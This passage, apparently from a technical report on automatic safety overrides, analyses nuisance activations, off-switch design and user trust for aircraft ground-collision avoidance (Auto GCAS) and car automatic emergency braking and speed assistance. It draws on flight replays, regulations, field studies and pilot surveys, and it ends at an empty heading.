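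LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of one nuisance activation in 1,000 flight hours for aircraft cruising over mountains, at least 1,000 feet above the ground. They would allow one in 10 hours for an aircraft that flies continuously at the minimum clearance in the terrain-warning standard. A pilot who flies 100 hours a year would have one nuisance activation a decade under the first goal and ten a year under the second.

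The stricter goal's ratio of about 100 nuisance activations per fatal accident includes many accidents that Auto GCAS can't prevent, such as those caused by engine failures. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents in general aviation, or about 0.26 per 100,000 hours. The stricter goal therefore allows about 390 nuisance activations for each fatal accident prevented. The looser goal would allow about 39,000, but the real ratio should be smaller because very low flying is more dangerous than average.

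The stricter goal has a rather weak basis, because it comes from a limit on equipment reliability, not from evidence about how many interruptions pilots will tolerate. Like the proposed limits on failures, it is taken from the FAA's guidance for airliner collision avoidance, which allows the equipment to fail to perform its function once in 1,000 hours. LeClair and colleagues count a nuisance activation as such a failure.

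A limit of one unneeded activation per 1,000 hours is useful because engineers can test a system against it. If unneeded activations occur independently, 3,000 hours of testing without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. A single unneeded activation would raise the required testing time to about 4,700 hours, and two would raise it to about 6,300.

### Replaying real flights

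Few test programmes can afford to fly 3,000 hours, but they can use recordings of other people's flights. Most aircraft broadcast their position and velocity about once a second through a system called ADS-B, and anyone with a receiver can record the signals. Hook and colleagues, mostly at the University of Tulsa, used broadcasts from Cessna 172s flying near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County from January to April 2021.

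The collision software needs the aircraft's bank angle and g-load, which the broadcasts don't include. The researchers calculated both from changes in the aircraft's track and climb, and interpolated between broadcasts. They then ran NASA's ground collision avoidance software at each moment of each flight and recorded when it would have taken control. The software chooses among the same three escape paths as the software on NASA's small drone.

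The replay covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. The software would have activated 6,757 times, or twice an hour, and at least once in 34% of the segments. None of these flights ended in a collision, so nearly all the activations would probably have been unneeded.

Two activations an hour is 2,000 times the goal for cruise, but most of the activations happened near runways, where that goal doesn't apply. A fair comparison would count only the hours in cruise. Even if all 3,377 hours had been in cruise, the goal would have allowed only three or four activations.

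The average also hides large differences between flights. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Activations in a segment | Share of segments | Share of all activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.0% | – |
| 1 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 43.5% |

About 4% of segments produced over 40% of the activations, averaging eight each. Hook and colleagues found that the worst cases were mostly training flights, in which a pilot repeatedly touches down, takes off again and circles back to the runway. A student on such a flight might get the same nuisance activation on every circuit, while someone flying an identical aircraft they own between two airports might get none.

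The segments averaged only about 25 minutes. The researchers started a new segment whenever the signal disappeared for more than 30 seconds, so one flight could count as several segments. The share of whole flights with an activation was therefore probably higher than 34%.

### Suppressing activations near runways

NASA's software already included a partial remedy, which blocks activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. Hook and colleagues tested it by replaying the March 2021 flights with and without it.

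| March 2021 (2,318 segments, about 930 hours) | Suppression off | Suppression on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segments without an activation | 40.2% | 66.3% |
| Activations | 3,482 | 1,819 |
| Activations per hour | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Suppression removed nearly half the activations, but many of the rest occurred just outside the rectangles, as aircraft lined up to land. Others occurred because satellite position errors placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was on it. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of the nearest runway instead. That would probably remove many more, but it would further reduce protection on the approach.

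### A high protection rate can hide the problem

In a separate test, Hook and colleagues measured how well the same software prevented crashes. They simulated 64,493 random flight conditions over a part of southern California that is flat in the north and mountainous in the south. The software activated 49,804 times, and the aircraft cleared the ground in 98.45% of those cases. Many of the 771 crashes began at very low speed over steep terrain, where a Cessna has little ability to climb.

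The simulation also helps explain the nuisance activations. The software is supposed to act when its predicted escape path comes within 50 feet of the ground, but most of the simulated aircraft cleared the ground by more than that. In earlier tests, the predicted paths were all lower than the aircraft's real path. The stored map also tended to place the ground about 15 feet too high, because its designers allowed errors only in the safe direction. Both errors reduce the chance of a crash but make early activation more likely.

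A team that ran only the simulation would have concluded that the software was nearly ready. Hook and colleagues call its protection exceptional and its nuisance performance "marginally acceptable", which seems generous for software that would interrupt a third of flights. A numerical goal set before the test would have made that judgement easier to check.

### What a replay leaves out

The reconstructed flights only approximated the real ones. Hook and colleagues had no wind data, so they treated speed over the ground as airspeed. Their calculations were least accurate in tight, continuous spirals. In under 1% of cases the broadcast altitude was wrong, and the aircraft appeared to drop almost to zero feet within seconds. A real installation would have better data and might avoid some of these activations.

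On one training flight, the pilot practised emergency landings away from any runway, and the researchers judged that several of the activations were warranted. The software could not detect that the pilot meant to descend that low. Someone therefore has to inspect the activations before counting them all as nuisances, and reviewers may disagree.

A replay also can't show how an activation would have changed the rest of the flight. The aircraft would have climbed and the pilot would have reacted, perhaps by disconnecting the system. If the software activates three times during one recorded approach, a real pilot might have experienced only the first. The count of activations may therefore be too high, but counting affected flights avoids this problem.

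Finally, the data came from one type of aircraft in one area. Pilots elsewhere may do less training or fly closer to mountains, so the rate of two an hour may not apply to them.

### Why a small flight test gave a better result

LeClair and colleagues report low nuisance from 53 test flights, totaling 61.3 hours, of another version of NASA's software. The flights included cruise, flight at 500 feet above the ground, and operations around airports. At the replay's rate of two activations an hour, the crews would have experienced about 120 activations, so the two results differ by more than chance would explain.

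The flight test and the replay differed in software version and in the kind of flying. Test pilots follow a plan and know what the system will do, while the replay included many students flying circuits. The flight test also used the aircraft's own sensors, so it didn't have the replay's reconstruction errors. It is hard to tell which of these differences mattered most.

A flight test is the better way to learn whether the equipment works and what a recovery feels like, but this one was too short to measure rare nuisance activations. Even if there had been none, the result would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.05 an hour, which is 50 times the goal for cruise. The test could have been long enough to check the looser goal of one in 10 hours if the crews had spent at least 30 of the test hours at very low level without an activation.

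### The US standard for automatic braking

For cars, NHTSA's stricter braking standard, FMVSS 127, includes two false-activation tests (Federal Register, 2024). In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. The car fails if its automatic system adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. That much extra braking takes nearly 9 km/h off the car's speed every second, which the driver would notice.

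These tests cover two situations known to confuse sensors, but they are a poor measure of how often a car will brake falsely on the road. A car could pass both and still brake for a bridge or a shadow once a month. The regulator would need thousands of hours of ordinary driving to measure that rate, and a test track can't provide them.

The rest of the standard gives manufacturers a reason to make their systems more sensitive. In the main tests, the car must not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead. Manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA rejected both requests in the Federal Register, saying that one vehicle had already met the requirements in testing, that much of the fleet had improved quickly, and that the law allows standards that force manufacturers to develop better technology.

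There are reasonable arguments for and against the request for repeated runs. A car that hits the dummy in 10% of runs would pass a five-out-of-seven rule 97% of the time, which is too lenient for a safety standard. If it had to avoid the dummy in all seven runs, it would pass 48% of the time. A manufacturer that wants to be sure of passing every run therefore needs a large margin, and the cheapest way to get it may be to make the car brake earlier.

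The standard does little to discourage early braking. NHTSA removed the word "imminent" from the main test of braking for other vehicles to make clear that the test does not evaluate when the brakes come on. A car that brakes too early for most drivers can pass as easily as one that waits. The two false-activation tests don't catch early braking either, because neither has a real obstacle in the car's path.

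### The standard's uncertain status

NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and amended it that November, with a deadline of September 2029 for large manufacturers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review it. In January 2025, NHTSA delayed the date on which the amendments took effect. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the lawsuit, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left manufacturers unsure when the standard would apply, and in what form.

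The two-year delay that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 would give small manufacturers until September 2032. According to the press release's headline, the department "extends" the deadline, but this is only a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after publication. The agency's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". That supports the manufacturers' doubts about the original deadline, though not necessarily their request for easier tests. Perez reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety found the delay confusing because the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

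The delay would also postpone the false-activation tests. Millions of drivers will have formed an opinion of AEB before any car has to pass these tests.

### What happened in 150 trucks

Researchers can measure false braking directly by recording what happens on the road. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016), conducted for NHTSA, followed 150 lorries from seven US companies for a year. Cameras filmed the road and the driver's face whenever a lorry was moving. The study recorded about 85,000 hours of driving and 885,000 system activations, or about ten an hour. Most were warnings about following distance or drifting out of the lane.

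The team could not watch 885,000 video clips, so it reviewed 6,000. These included every automatic braking event, every urgent collision warning and a sample of the milder warnings. The reviewers asked whether the system had reacted to a valid object, and whether the driver needed to do anything to avoid a crash. The lorries had systems from two manufacturers, referred to as Company A and Company B.

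| Automatic braking events | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crash, near-crash or similar conflict followed | 31% | 60% |
| Valid object, but no avoidance needed | 68% | 13% |
| No valid object in the lane | 0.4% | 27% |

Company A looks far better than Company B if a safety manager counts only braking for objects that weren't there. But if the manager counts all unneeded braking, Company B does better, at 40% compared with Company A's 68%. Neither measure is wrong. Drivers may mind less when a lorry brakes for a real car turning off the road than when it brakes for nothing, because they can see the reason.

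The force of the braking also matters, because a count that treats light braking like a hard stop on a motorway would exaggerate the nuisance. Company B's false activations lasted 0.29 seconds on average, at 0.15 g, which would slow a lorry by only about 1.5 km/h. Company A's lasted 0.1 seconds and did not slow the lorry at all. Most of these activations would probably have stayed within the 0.25 g limit in the later standard for cars.

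By these figures, Company A's system braked unnecessarily about twice for each useful activation, and Company B's less than once. These ratios are much lower than the 100 to 1 in the base-rate example at the start, mainly because the study also counts activations in near-crashes and milder conflicts as useful, and drivers would have escaped most of these anyway. In over three million miles, Grove and colleagues found no rear-end crashes of the type the systems are meant to prevent, so they could not calculate the number of unneeded activations per crash avoided.

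Warnings about stationary objects were much less reliable. About 97% were false for both companies, often because the radar had detected something overhead or at the side of a curve. Grove and colleagues suggest adding such scenes to test procedures. The steel plate and parked cars in the US standard don't reproduce an overhead sign or a bridge.

The systems in the study date from around 2013, and newer sensors should make fewer mistakes of this kind. The study's method is now more useful than its numbers, because it separates braking when there was no hazard from braking too soon and records how hard the vehicle braked.

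### Complaints, investigations and recalls

Most manufacturers don't publish data like these, so outsiders usually learn about phantom braking from complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. The drivers had been using assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, so AEB was not necessarily the cause. The agency also began investigating Honda's automatic braking that month, and in 2024 it expanded that investigation to nearly three million Accords and CR-Vs.

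Complaints can reveal a problem but can't measure its rate. If each of the Teslas drove 200 hours in those nine months, the drivers filed one complaint for every 235,000 hours. The true rate of phantom braking could easily be a hundred times higher, because most people who experience it never report it to a regulator. Publicity can also increase complaints even if the cars haven't changed.

Some unneeded interventions have led to recalls. Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in 2019 because their software could detect obstacles that weren't there and brake. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update to its experimental driving software caused false collision warnings and sometimes unexpected braking. The Tesla case is a good reason to repeat nuisance tests for every update, since an update can introduce faults that the previous version didn't have.

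### A procedure for designers

These cases suggest a sequence of tests for a new protective override:

1. **Replay ordinary use.** Run the software on recordings of normal operation, including activities that look dangerous but aren't, such as practice landings. Use enough hours to test the goal, and run the same recordings again whenever the software changes.
2. **Count per hour and per user.** An hourly rate shows whether the system meets the goal. The number of activations each person meets shows whether a small group, such as student pilots, will have a much worse experience than the rest.
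3. **Inspect the clusters.** Plot the activations on a map and review the places and manoeuvres that produce the most. Review every strong intervention and a sample of the mild ones, as Grove and colleagues did. Then check that any fix hasn't reduced protection.
4. **Release the software silently.** Install it on customers' aircraft or cars, where it records when it would have acted but does not act. This provides real sensor data without annoying anyone.
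5. **Switch it on and keep counting.** Record how hard and how long each activation was, and whether the operator cancelled it.

The system protects nobody during a silent release, but for light aircraft a short trial would include few preventable accidents. By the figures used above, 3,000 hours of silent flying would include about 0.008 fatal accidents that the system could have prevented. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 100 hours a year each would reach 3,000 hours in 11 days. If the designers left the system silent for the whole year, the expected number of preventable fatal accidents would rise to about 0.25.

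Silent data also can't show how people will react. Pilots can't say whether they mind recoveries they don't feel, and drivers won't start following other cars more closely because of automatic braking that never happens. Designers can learn this only by switching the system on, perhaps for a small group first.

Designers should also decide in advance what count would make them withdraw or change the software. Suppose the goal is one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours and the fleet flies 10,000 hours a month. A system that just meets the goal will cause an average of ten a month, and 17 or more in only about 3% of months. A month with 17 is a good reason to investigate. If all 17 came from one flying school, the designers should probably look at the school's runway before they change the software for everyone.

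## Whether to provide an off switch, and what people do with it

Very few drivers switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB), even in cars that let them. Many more switch off lane-departure and speed-limit warnings, which are gentler but far more frequent. The reasons for this difference matter when deciding whether to fit an off switch, and what kind.

### What researchers found in parked cars

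The best evidence comes from IIHS, which in 2015, 2016 and 2023 checked the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service.

In the first study, which covered Hondas, 183 of 184 cars had forward collision warning on, but only a third had lane departure warning on, according to the trade magazine ITS International. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine makers. Of the 983 cars with a lane system, which warns a drifting driver, steers the car back, or both, 51% had it on. Front crash prevention, meaning a collision warning with or without AEB, was on in 93% of the cars that had it.

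In the largest study, from 2023, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino checked 2,384 cars at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, and found lane systems switched on in 87% (*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, 2024).

| Maker | Cars | Main lane alert | Lane system on | Automatic steering on, where fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazda | 718 | Driver chooses vibration or sound | 99% | 97% |
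| Volvo | 724 | Vibration | 93% | 89% |
| Ford | 325 | Vibration | 78% | 35% |
| Honda | 374 | Vibration, then sound | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | 202 | Sound | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | 41 | Sound | 56% | 46% |

The rise from 51% to 87% exaggerates the change, because Mazdas and Volvos made up 60% of the later sample. If each maker counted equally, the later figure would be 77%. Still, use of automatic steering rose in Fords, Hondas and Volvos alike.

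Cox and colleagues could check front crash prevention on only 293 vehicles, because they studied systems that stay off once the driver turns them off. The makers in the study have largely stopped offering that option for automatic emergency braking. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the vehicles checked. The rate was lowest for Ford's F-150 pickup, at 86% of 96 trucks.

Crash records show a similar pattern. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt read the data recorders of 150 crashed Hondas for *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*. Collision warning and AEB were on in 149 of the cars, and the lane system was on in 73. If AEB prevents crashes, cars with AEB off should be overrepresented among crashed cars, so it is striking that there was only one. But some of these Hondas may not have had a lasting off setting.

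### What drivers say they do

Reports of how many drivers switch off safety technology can sound much more alarming. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech Meant To Save* (2026) puts the share at 20%, while Hines (2026), in *New IAG study*, reports that the Australian insurer IAG found 60%.

These figures cover safety systems in general, so they don't necessarily conflict with the dealership studies. Suppose every car has five systems, and each has an independent 17% chance of being switched off. About 61% of drivers will then have switched off at least one, although each system is on in 83% of cars. A headline figure of 60% therefore can't show how many drivers have turned off AEB.

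Drivers are also bad at predicting their own behaviour. Cox and colleagues cite a survey in which over 60% of US drivers said they would keep an audible speed warning on if their car had one. In their own study, the warning was on in only 14% of the 763 cars that had one.

### Why people switch off the milder systems

The most obvious explanation is how often each system activates. A lane warning goes off whenever a driver changes lanes without signalling, which many do every day, whereas AEB may not act for years. In the survey by Reagan and colleagues, drivers whose lane systems were off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary.

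Automatic steering doesn't seem to deter drivers from using lane systems. Cox and colleagues estimate that systems able to steer were 54% more likely to be on than those that could only warn, although only 22 cars had the warning alone. The 2016 study found a difference in the same direction. Ford drivers are an exception, since more of them chose the warning alone (42%) than any setting with steering (35%).

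Whether drivers leave a system on also varies with the type of alert. In 2016, lane systems that vibrated were 16% more likely to be on than those that beeped, and in 2023 the two makers that relied on sound had the lowest share of systems switched on. Passengers can hear a beep, so a driver who is changing lanes on purpose may find it embarrassing as well as useless.

The first of three rival explanations is that people leave their cars as the factory set them. Reagan and colleagues found most optional settings still at the default, which probably explains much of the low use of speed warnings. The manual for the 2017 Mazda CX-5 lists the speed warning as off by default. If other Mazdas left the factory the same way, that would help explain why only 22% had the visual warning on and 2% the sound. Honda's manuals list the visual warning as on by default in three of five models, and 78% of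 Hondas had it on. Low use of a feature that comes switched off is therefore weak evidence that drivers dislike it.

Defaults are a less convincing explanation for lane systems. Cox and colleagues found that, after allowing for a car's age, its lane system was about 2% less likely to be on for each extra 10,000 miles driven. A factory setting doesn't change with mileage, so some drivers probably turned the system off after driving with it. The effect is small, though, and people who drive a lot may differ in other ways.

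Another possibility is that drivers turn off whatever is easiest to turn off. Lane systems were on in 93% of cars that controlled them through a menu and 81% of cars with a button. After adjusting for maker and other differences, Cox and colleagues estimated a 15% advantage for menus. But Cox told F&I and Showroom that newer designs are a little harder to turn off and much less annoying, and a study of parked cars can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. The 2015 Honda study included six CR-Vs with a button for automatic braking, and it was on in all six. With so few cars, the true share with it off could be as high as 39%. An easy switch probably matters most once a driver is annoyed enough to look for it.

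Finally, drivers may leave AEB on because they have never experienced it or don't know they have it. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) cites a US study in which about 81% of new-car buyers and 71% of used-car buyers knew about the assistance systems in their cars. If 20% of drivers are unaware of AEB and so can't have switched it off, the share with it off rises only slightly, from 7% of all drivers to about 9% of those who know about it. But the paper also cites a Dutch survey in which 65% to 83% of owners were unaware of their systems. If that were true of AEB, 20% to 41% of the drivers who knew about it would have turned it off.

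The 93% figure is therefore good evidence that drivers tolerate AEB at the rate it now intervenes, but much weaker evidence that they trust it. If a stricter standard leads manufacturers to make AEB brake earlier, more drivers will notice the system, and the figure could fall.

### What the rules allow

| Rule | Can the driver switch the system off? | When does it come back on? |
| --- | --- | --- |
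| FMVSS 127 (US, AEB) | Not with a dedicated control, except in police vehicles | At each start, except in low-range four-wheel drive |
| UN Regulation 152 (Europe and elsewhere, AEB) | Yes, with at least two deliberate actions | At each start |
| EU rules on speed assistance | Yes | At each start |

Suppliers and several carmakers asked NHTSA to copy the UN rule. They argued that a switch would reduce customers' dissatisfaction, and the car dealers' association cited a survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. Honda and the dealers added that banning the switch might lead to many more false activations. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed any switch. If NHTSA allowed one, the group wanted it to work only when the car was stationary and to require several steps to use.

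NHTSA rejected a dedicated off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB). It said that nobody had shown a safety need for one, that better engineering should fix false activations, and that AEB had been on sale too long for driver acceptance to be a reasonable concern. The observed rates partly support this. Even if 41% of drivers are less than satisfied, far fewer turn the system off when they can.

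The long experience with AEB is less reassuring than NHTSA suggests, because those cars didn't have to meet the new standard. NHTSA seems less sure now, since it asked for evidence on the safety risks of unexpected braking in its November 2026 announcement. But none of the changes it listed there would restore a switch.

### Legitimate needs and workarounds

Some drivers have good reasons to turn AEB off. Hard braking can make a car jack-knife if it is towing a trailer without brakes, and a snowplough can block the sensors. Manufacturers also mentioned car washes, racetracks, tyre chains and off-road driving. A parts makers' association pointed out that some drivers turn AEB off because a particular structure reliably triggers it.

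NHTSA expects cars to detect trailers and ploughs and disable AEB automatically. One manufacturer already does this with plough blades, and AEB returns when the owner removes the hardware. This works better than relying on the owner's memory. Ford lets F-150 owners turn AEB off partly because they may fit ploughs, but Cox and colleagues found it off in 14% of these trucks between August and October, when few owners in Washington would have had a plough attached. Most of those owners had probably turned it off for another reason or forgotten to turn it back on.

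With automatic detection, a driver towing a heavy trailer loses AEB for the whole journey, even if the trailer has good brakes. Police officers also sometimes hit a suspect's car on purpose or drive close together in an escort, and no sensor can reliably distinguish this from a mistake. NHTSA therefore allows an off switch in vehicles that police agencies own.

Military pilots may have similar needs. Auto GCAS has no way to detect that a mission will fly low over ground where the crew has found the map to be wrong. Letting the crew switch the system off for that flight would be safer than leaving them to fight it near the ground.

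If there is no off switch, some operators will find another way to disable the system. The carmakers' alliance warned that drivers might turn off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, because in some cars this also disables AEB. A driver who only wanted to stop false braking would then lose both protections. NHTSA replied that manufacturers decide whether to link the two, and that AEB must turn back on the next time the car starts. This limits the loss of AEB to one trip, but that trip is more dangerous than it would have been with a separate AEB switch, which would have left stability control on.

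Owners can also modify their cars. US law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but the ban doesn't cover owners who do the work at home. A driver could also simply cover a sensor. FMVSS 127 requires a warning light when AEB isn't working, but the light would only remind the driver, not restore automatic braking.

### Speed warnings in Europe

Intelligent speed assistance, compulsory in new cars in the EU since July 2024, reads the speed limit from signs, a map or both. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), the system may sound a warning, make the accelerator harder to press or limit acceleration, but the driver can always override it. Manufacturers can also have it show a visual warning first and add a sound only if the driver doesn't slow down.

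The system comes back on each time the car starts, so researchers can't check parked cars to learn how many Europeans switch it off. They would need a record of each trip. There is better evidence on why drivers might want to switch it off.

*Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) describes a British vehicle-safety organisation's road tests of three cars. The worst car showed the correct limit over 91.3% of the distance, the measure of accuracy used in the EU rules, but at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed. The best scored 98.4% and 90.3%. The cars sometimes showed limits that don't exist on British roads, such as 5 mph and 100 mph.

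Measuring accuracy by distance can hide a serious fault. If the limit changes every 2 km and a car takes 200 m to detect each change, its reading will be right for 90% of the distance but wrong after every change. A driver who passes 20 changes a day would see about five wrong readings in the worst car Thatcham tested and two in the best. Only readings that are too low will cause unneeded warnings, but even one a day is far more than most drivers get from AEB. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* describes a study in which false alarms made drivers less willing to accept assistance systems.

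Thatcham wants regulators to test accuracy where limits change. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has also acknowledged the problem. *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Euro NCAP's Matthew Avery has promised to improve driver assistance.

Speed warnings are mild but important. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of audible speed warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. By NHTSA's figures, rear-end crashes caused about 5% of US road deaths in 2019. Speed warnings that people left on might therefore save roughly as many lives as preventing every fatal rear-end crash.

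### Choosing a switch

The F-150 figures allow a rough comparison of AEB designs. The comparison assumes, as Cicchino found, that a warning with braking prevents 50% of crashes into the car ahead and a warning alone prevents 27%. It also assumes that the 14% of drivers who turn the system off are at the same risk as everyone else.

| Design | What the 14% do | Crashes prevented across the fleet |
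| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting switch | Leave the system off | 43% |
| Lasting switch that turns off only the braking | Keep the warning | 47% |
| Switch that resets at each start | Turn the system off on a quarter of trips | 48% |
| No switch | Nothing | 50% |

The figure of a quarter is a guess, and drivers who dislike the system enough might turn it off on every trip. But a switch that resets seems to provide most of the benefit of having no switch.

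The best argument for having no switch is that AEB also protects pedestrians and people in other cars, who have no say in whether the driver leaves it on. The argument is weaker if the system often brakes for no reason, because false braking endangers the people behind. Leaving out the switch also removes a useful signal, since a manufacturer that sees many owners turning a system off knows something is wrong with it.

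An off switch that resets after each trip suits a temporary need, such as a visit to a racetrack, because the system turns itself back on even if the driver forgets. It works less well for a system that annoys people daily. They may get into the habit of switching the system off on every trip, and then the resetting switch protects them no better than one that doesn't reset.

An off switch that stays off makes sense when the need to turn the system off is permanent and the car can't detect it, or when the system does little to protect anyone else. Evidence from lane systems suggests putting this switch in a menu. Manufacturers can also let owners turn off the most annoying part separately, as in some Hyundais and Kias, which offer collision warnings without braking.

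For frequent warnings, a sensitivity setting is often better than an off switch. In the survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of drivers would accept an audible warning at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. A later warning can still reduce speeding. In an NHTSA study, a warning at 8 mph over the limit reduced both the time drivers spent more than 8 mph over it and the time they spent more than 20 mph over.

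Cox and colleagues suggest setting the warning threshold as a percentage of the speed limit. With a threshold 11% over the limit, the warning would come at about 28 mph in a 25 mph zone and 72 mph in a 65 mph zone, so it would allow the least speeding where pedestrians are most likely to be.

Such a setting is harder to justify for AEB, because braking later at high speed means a more severe crash. Designers can let drivers adjust the warning freely, but should be more cautious about letting them adjust the braking.

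## Building trust and measuring it

A driver who leaves automatic braking on may trust it or may never have thought about it, so researchers have to ask. Researchers funded by the US Air Force began asking about trust in Auto GCAS in 2012, two years before it entered service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes how a study of the people who built and tested the system led to a four-year study of the pilots who flew with it.

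### Why test pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and looked for common themes in their answers. The pilots cared most that the system avoided taking control when they didn't want it to. It also mattered that they had seen it work in testing, that its wings-level 5 g recovery matched their training, and that they could see a recovery coming. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the sides of the head-up display when the software predicts a possible collision. They move towards each other and meet when the recovery begins.

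In Lee and See's terms, the pilots had good information about the system's performance and process. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014) that the same pilots also had good information about its purpose, because they knew the people behind it. Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and pilots said the team's competence had raised their trust before they flew with the system. Pilots were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

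Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability, for when they started and for the present, on a graph with a diagonal line marking where the two would match. The 11 pilots who completed it tended to start below the line and end just under it. Because the pilots estimated the capability themselves, the graph shows that their trust came to closely match their beliefs about the system, but it can't establish good calibration without evidence that those beliefs were correct.

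These pilots had a median of 2.5 years' experience with Auto GCAS, and Koltai and colleagues warn that people involved in developing a system may be biased in its favour. Even so, the interviews revealed possible problems. Some pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves, which could lead them to switch it off. There was also gossip that Auto GCAS had failed in a crash, though the aircraft didn't have it.

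### What the first survey of squadron pilots measured

Lyons says in Air University's *Performance Wing Team Researches Human Machine Trust* that squadron pilots initially "did not really like" a system that takes full control.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (Richardson, Truong and Choi, 2019) analysed a survey of 142 of the 495 pilots then flying with Auto GCAS. The survey probably took place in spring 2015, since Lachance reports that the Air Force released a large survey that April. On a seven-point scale, the pilots' average ratings were 6.19 for usefulness, 5.95 for low nuisance and 5.2 for reliability, according to Richardson's dissertation.

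Only 17 of the 142 pilots had experienced an Auto GCAS activation, so the other 125 rated the system's usefulness and reliability mostly on its reputation. That reputation already included press reports from February 2015 crediting the system with saving an F-16 in Syria.

The nuisance rating has a better basis in experience, because a pilot who flies for months without an activation learns that the system seldom interferes. If activations occur at a steady rate of r per hour, the share of pilots who have had at least one after t hours is 1 − e^(−rt). If the average respondent had flown 100 hours with the system, a share of 12% implies about one activation per 780 hours, including any that were needed. The 100 hours is a guess, and with 50 hours the rate would be one per 390. Either way, most of these pilots had good reason to say Auto GCAS was not a nuisance, but little direct evidence that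 it would save them.

Richardson and colleagues used the survey to test a version of the technology acceptance model, in which people use a technology if they find it useful, and find it more useful if it is easy to use. They found a strong relationship between usefulness and "usage behavior", and a medium-sized one between ease of use and usefulness. But they measured usage behavior by asking pilots how confident they were in the system, not how often they left it on, so the first result shows only that pilots who found Auto GCAS useful also tended to be confident in it.

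Responses from the 353 pilots who did not respond could also have changed the average rating. If they had given the system's usefulness an average rating of 4, the midpoint of the scale, the average for all 495 pilots would have been 4.6 instead of 6.19.

### How trust grew in the squadrons

The survey was part of a longer study, which Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises year by year.

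| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Level of trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

Lyons's description of the first year is less favourable than the survey averages. Both can be accurate, because a pilot can find a system useful without trusting it, and an average can hide wide disagreement. Pilots knew little about Auto GCAS then, and early errors caused uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off, and some turned it off for formation flights. These practices are better evidence of use than the survey ratings, and they show that a unit's policy can matter as much as a pilot's opinion.

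Lyons calls a video of a student's rescue the tipping point in the second year. By the third year, there was also a video of a rescue involving a student and an instructor, and Auto GCAS had become part of pilots' training. Pilots had also practised with PARS, a related function that lets them trigger an automatic recovery themselves, so they could experience the manoeuvre without first getting into danger.

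By the third year, about two thirds of pilots had still never experienced an activation, so direct experience can't explain why trust was so widespread. The videos, training and practice recoveries probably did more to build it. This is encouraging for designers of other emergency systems, since most of their users will never need a rescue either. A safe demonstration can show users what an intervention feels like, but not how often the system fails.

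Videos of rescues have a similar limitation. A pilot who has seen several rescues and no failures may believe that the system always works. To calibrate trust, instructors should also show cases in which the system was inactive, acted too late or could not recover the aircraft.

The size of the increase is hard to judge. Lyons describes trust in words and gives no scores. The number of survey respondents fell by nearly half, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to keep answering. The surveys and interviews produced 721 responses from about 500 pilots, so some pilots took part more than once, but the summary doesn't show how any individual's trust changed. The researchers passed their findings to engineers, who improved the system, so some of the increase may be a reasonable response to a better product.

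### What car owners said about automatic braking

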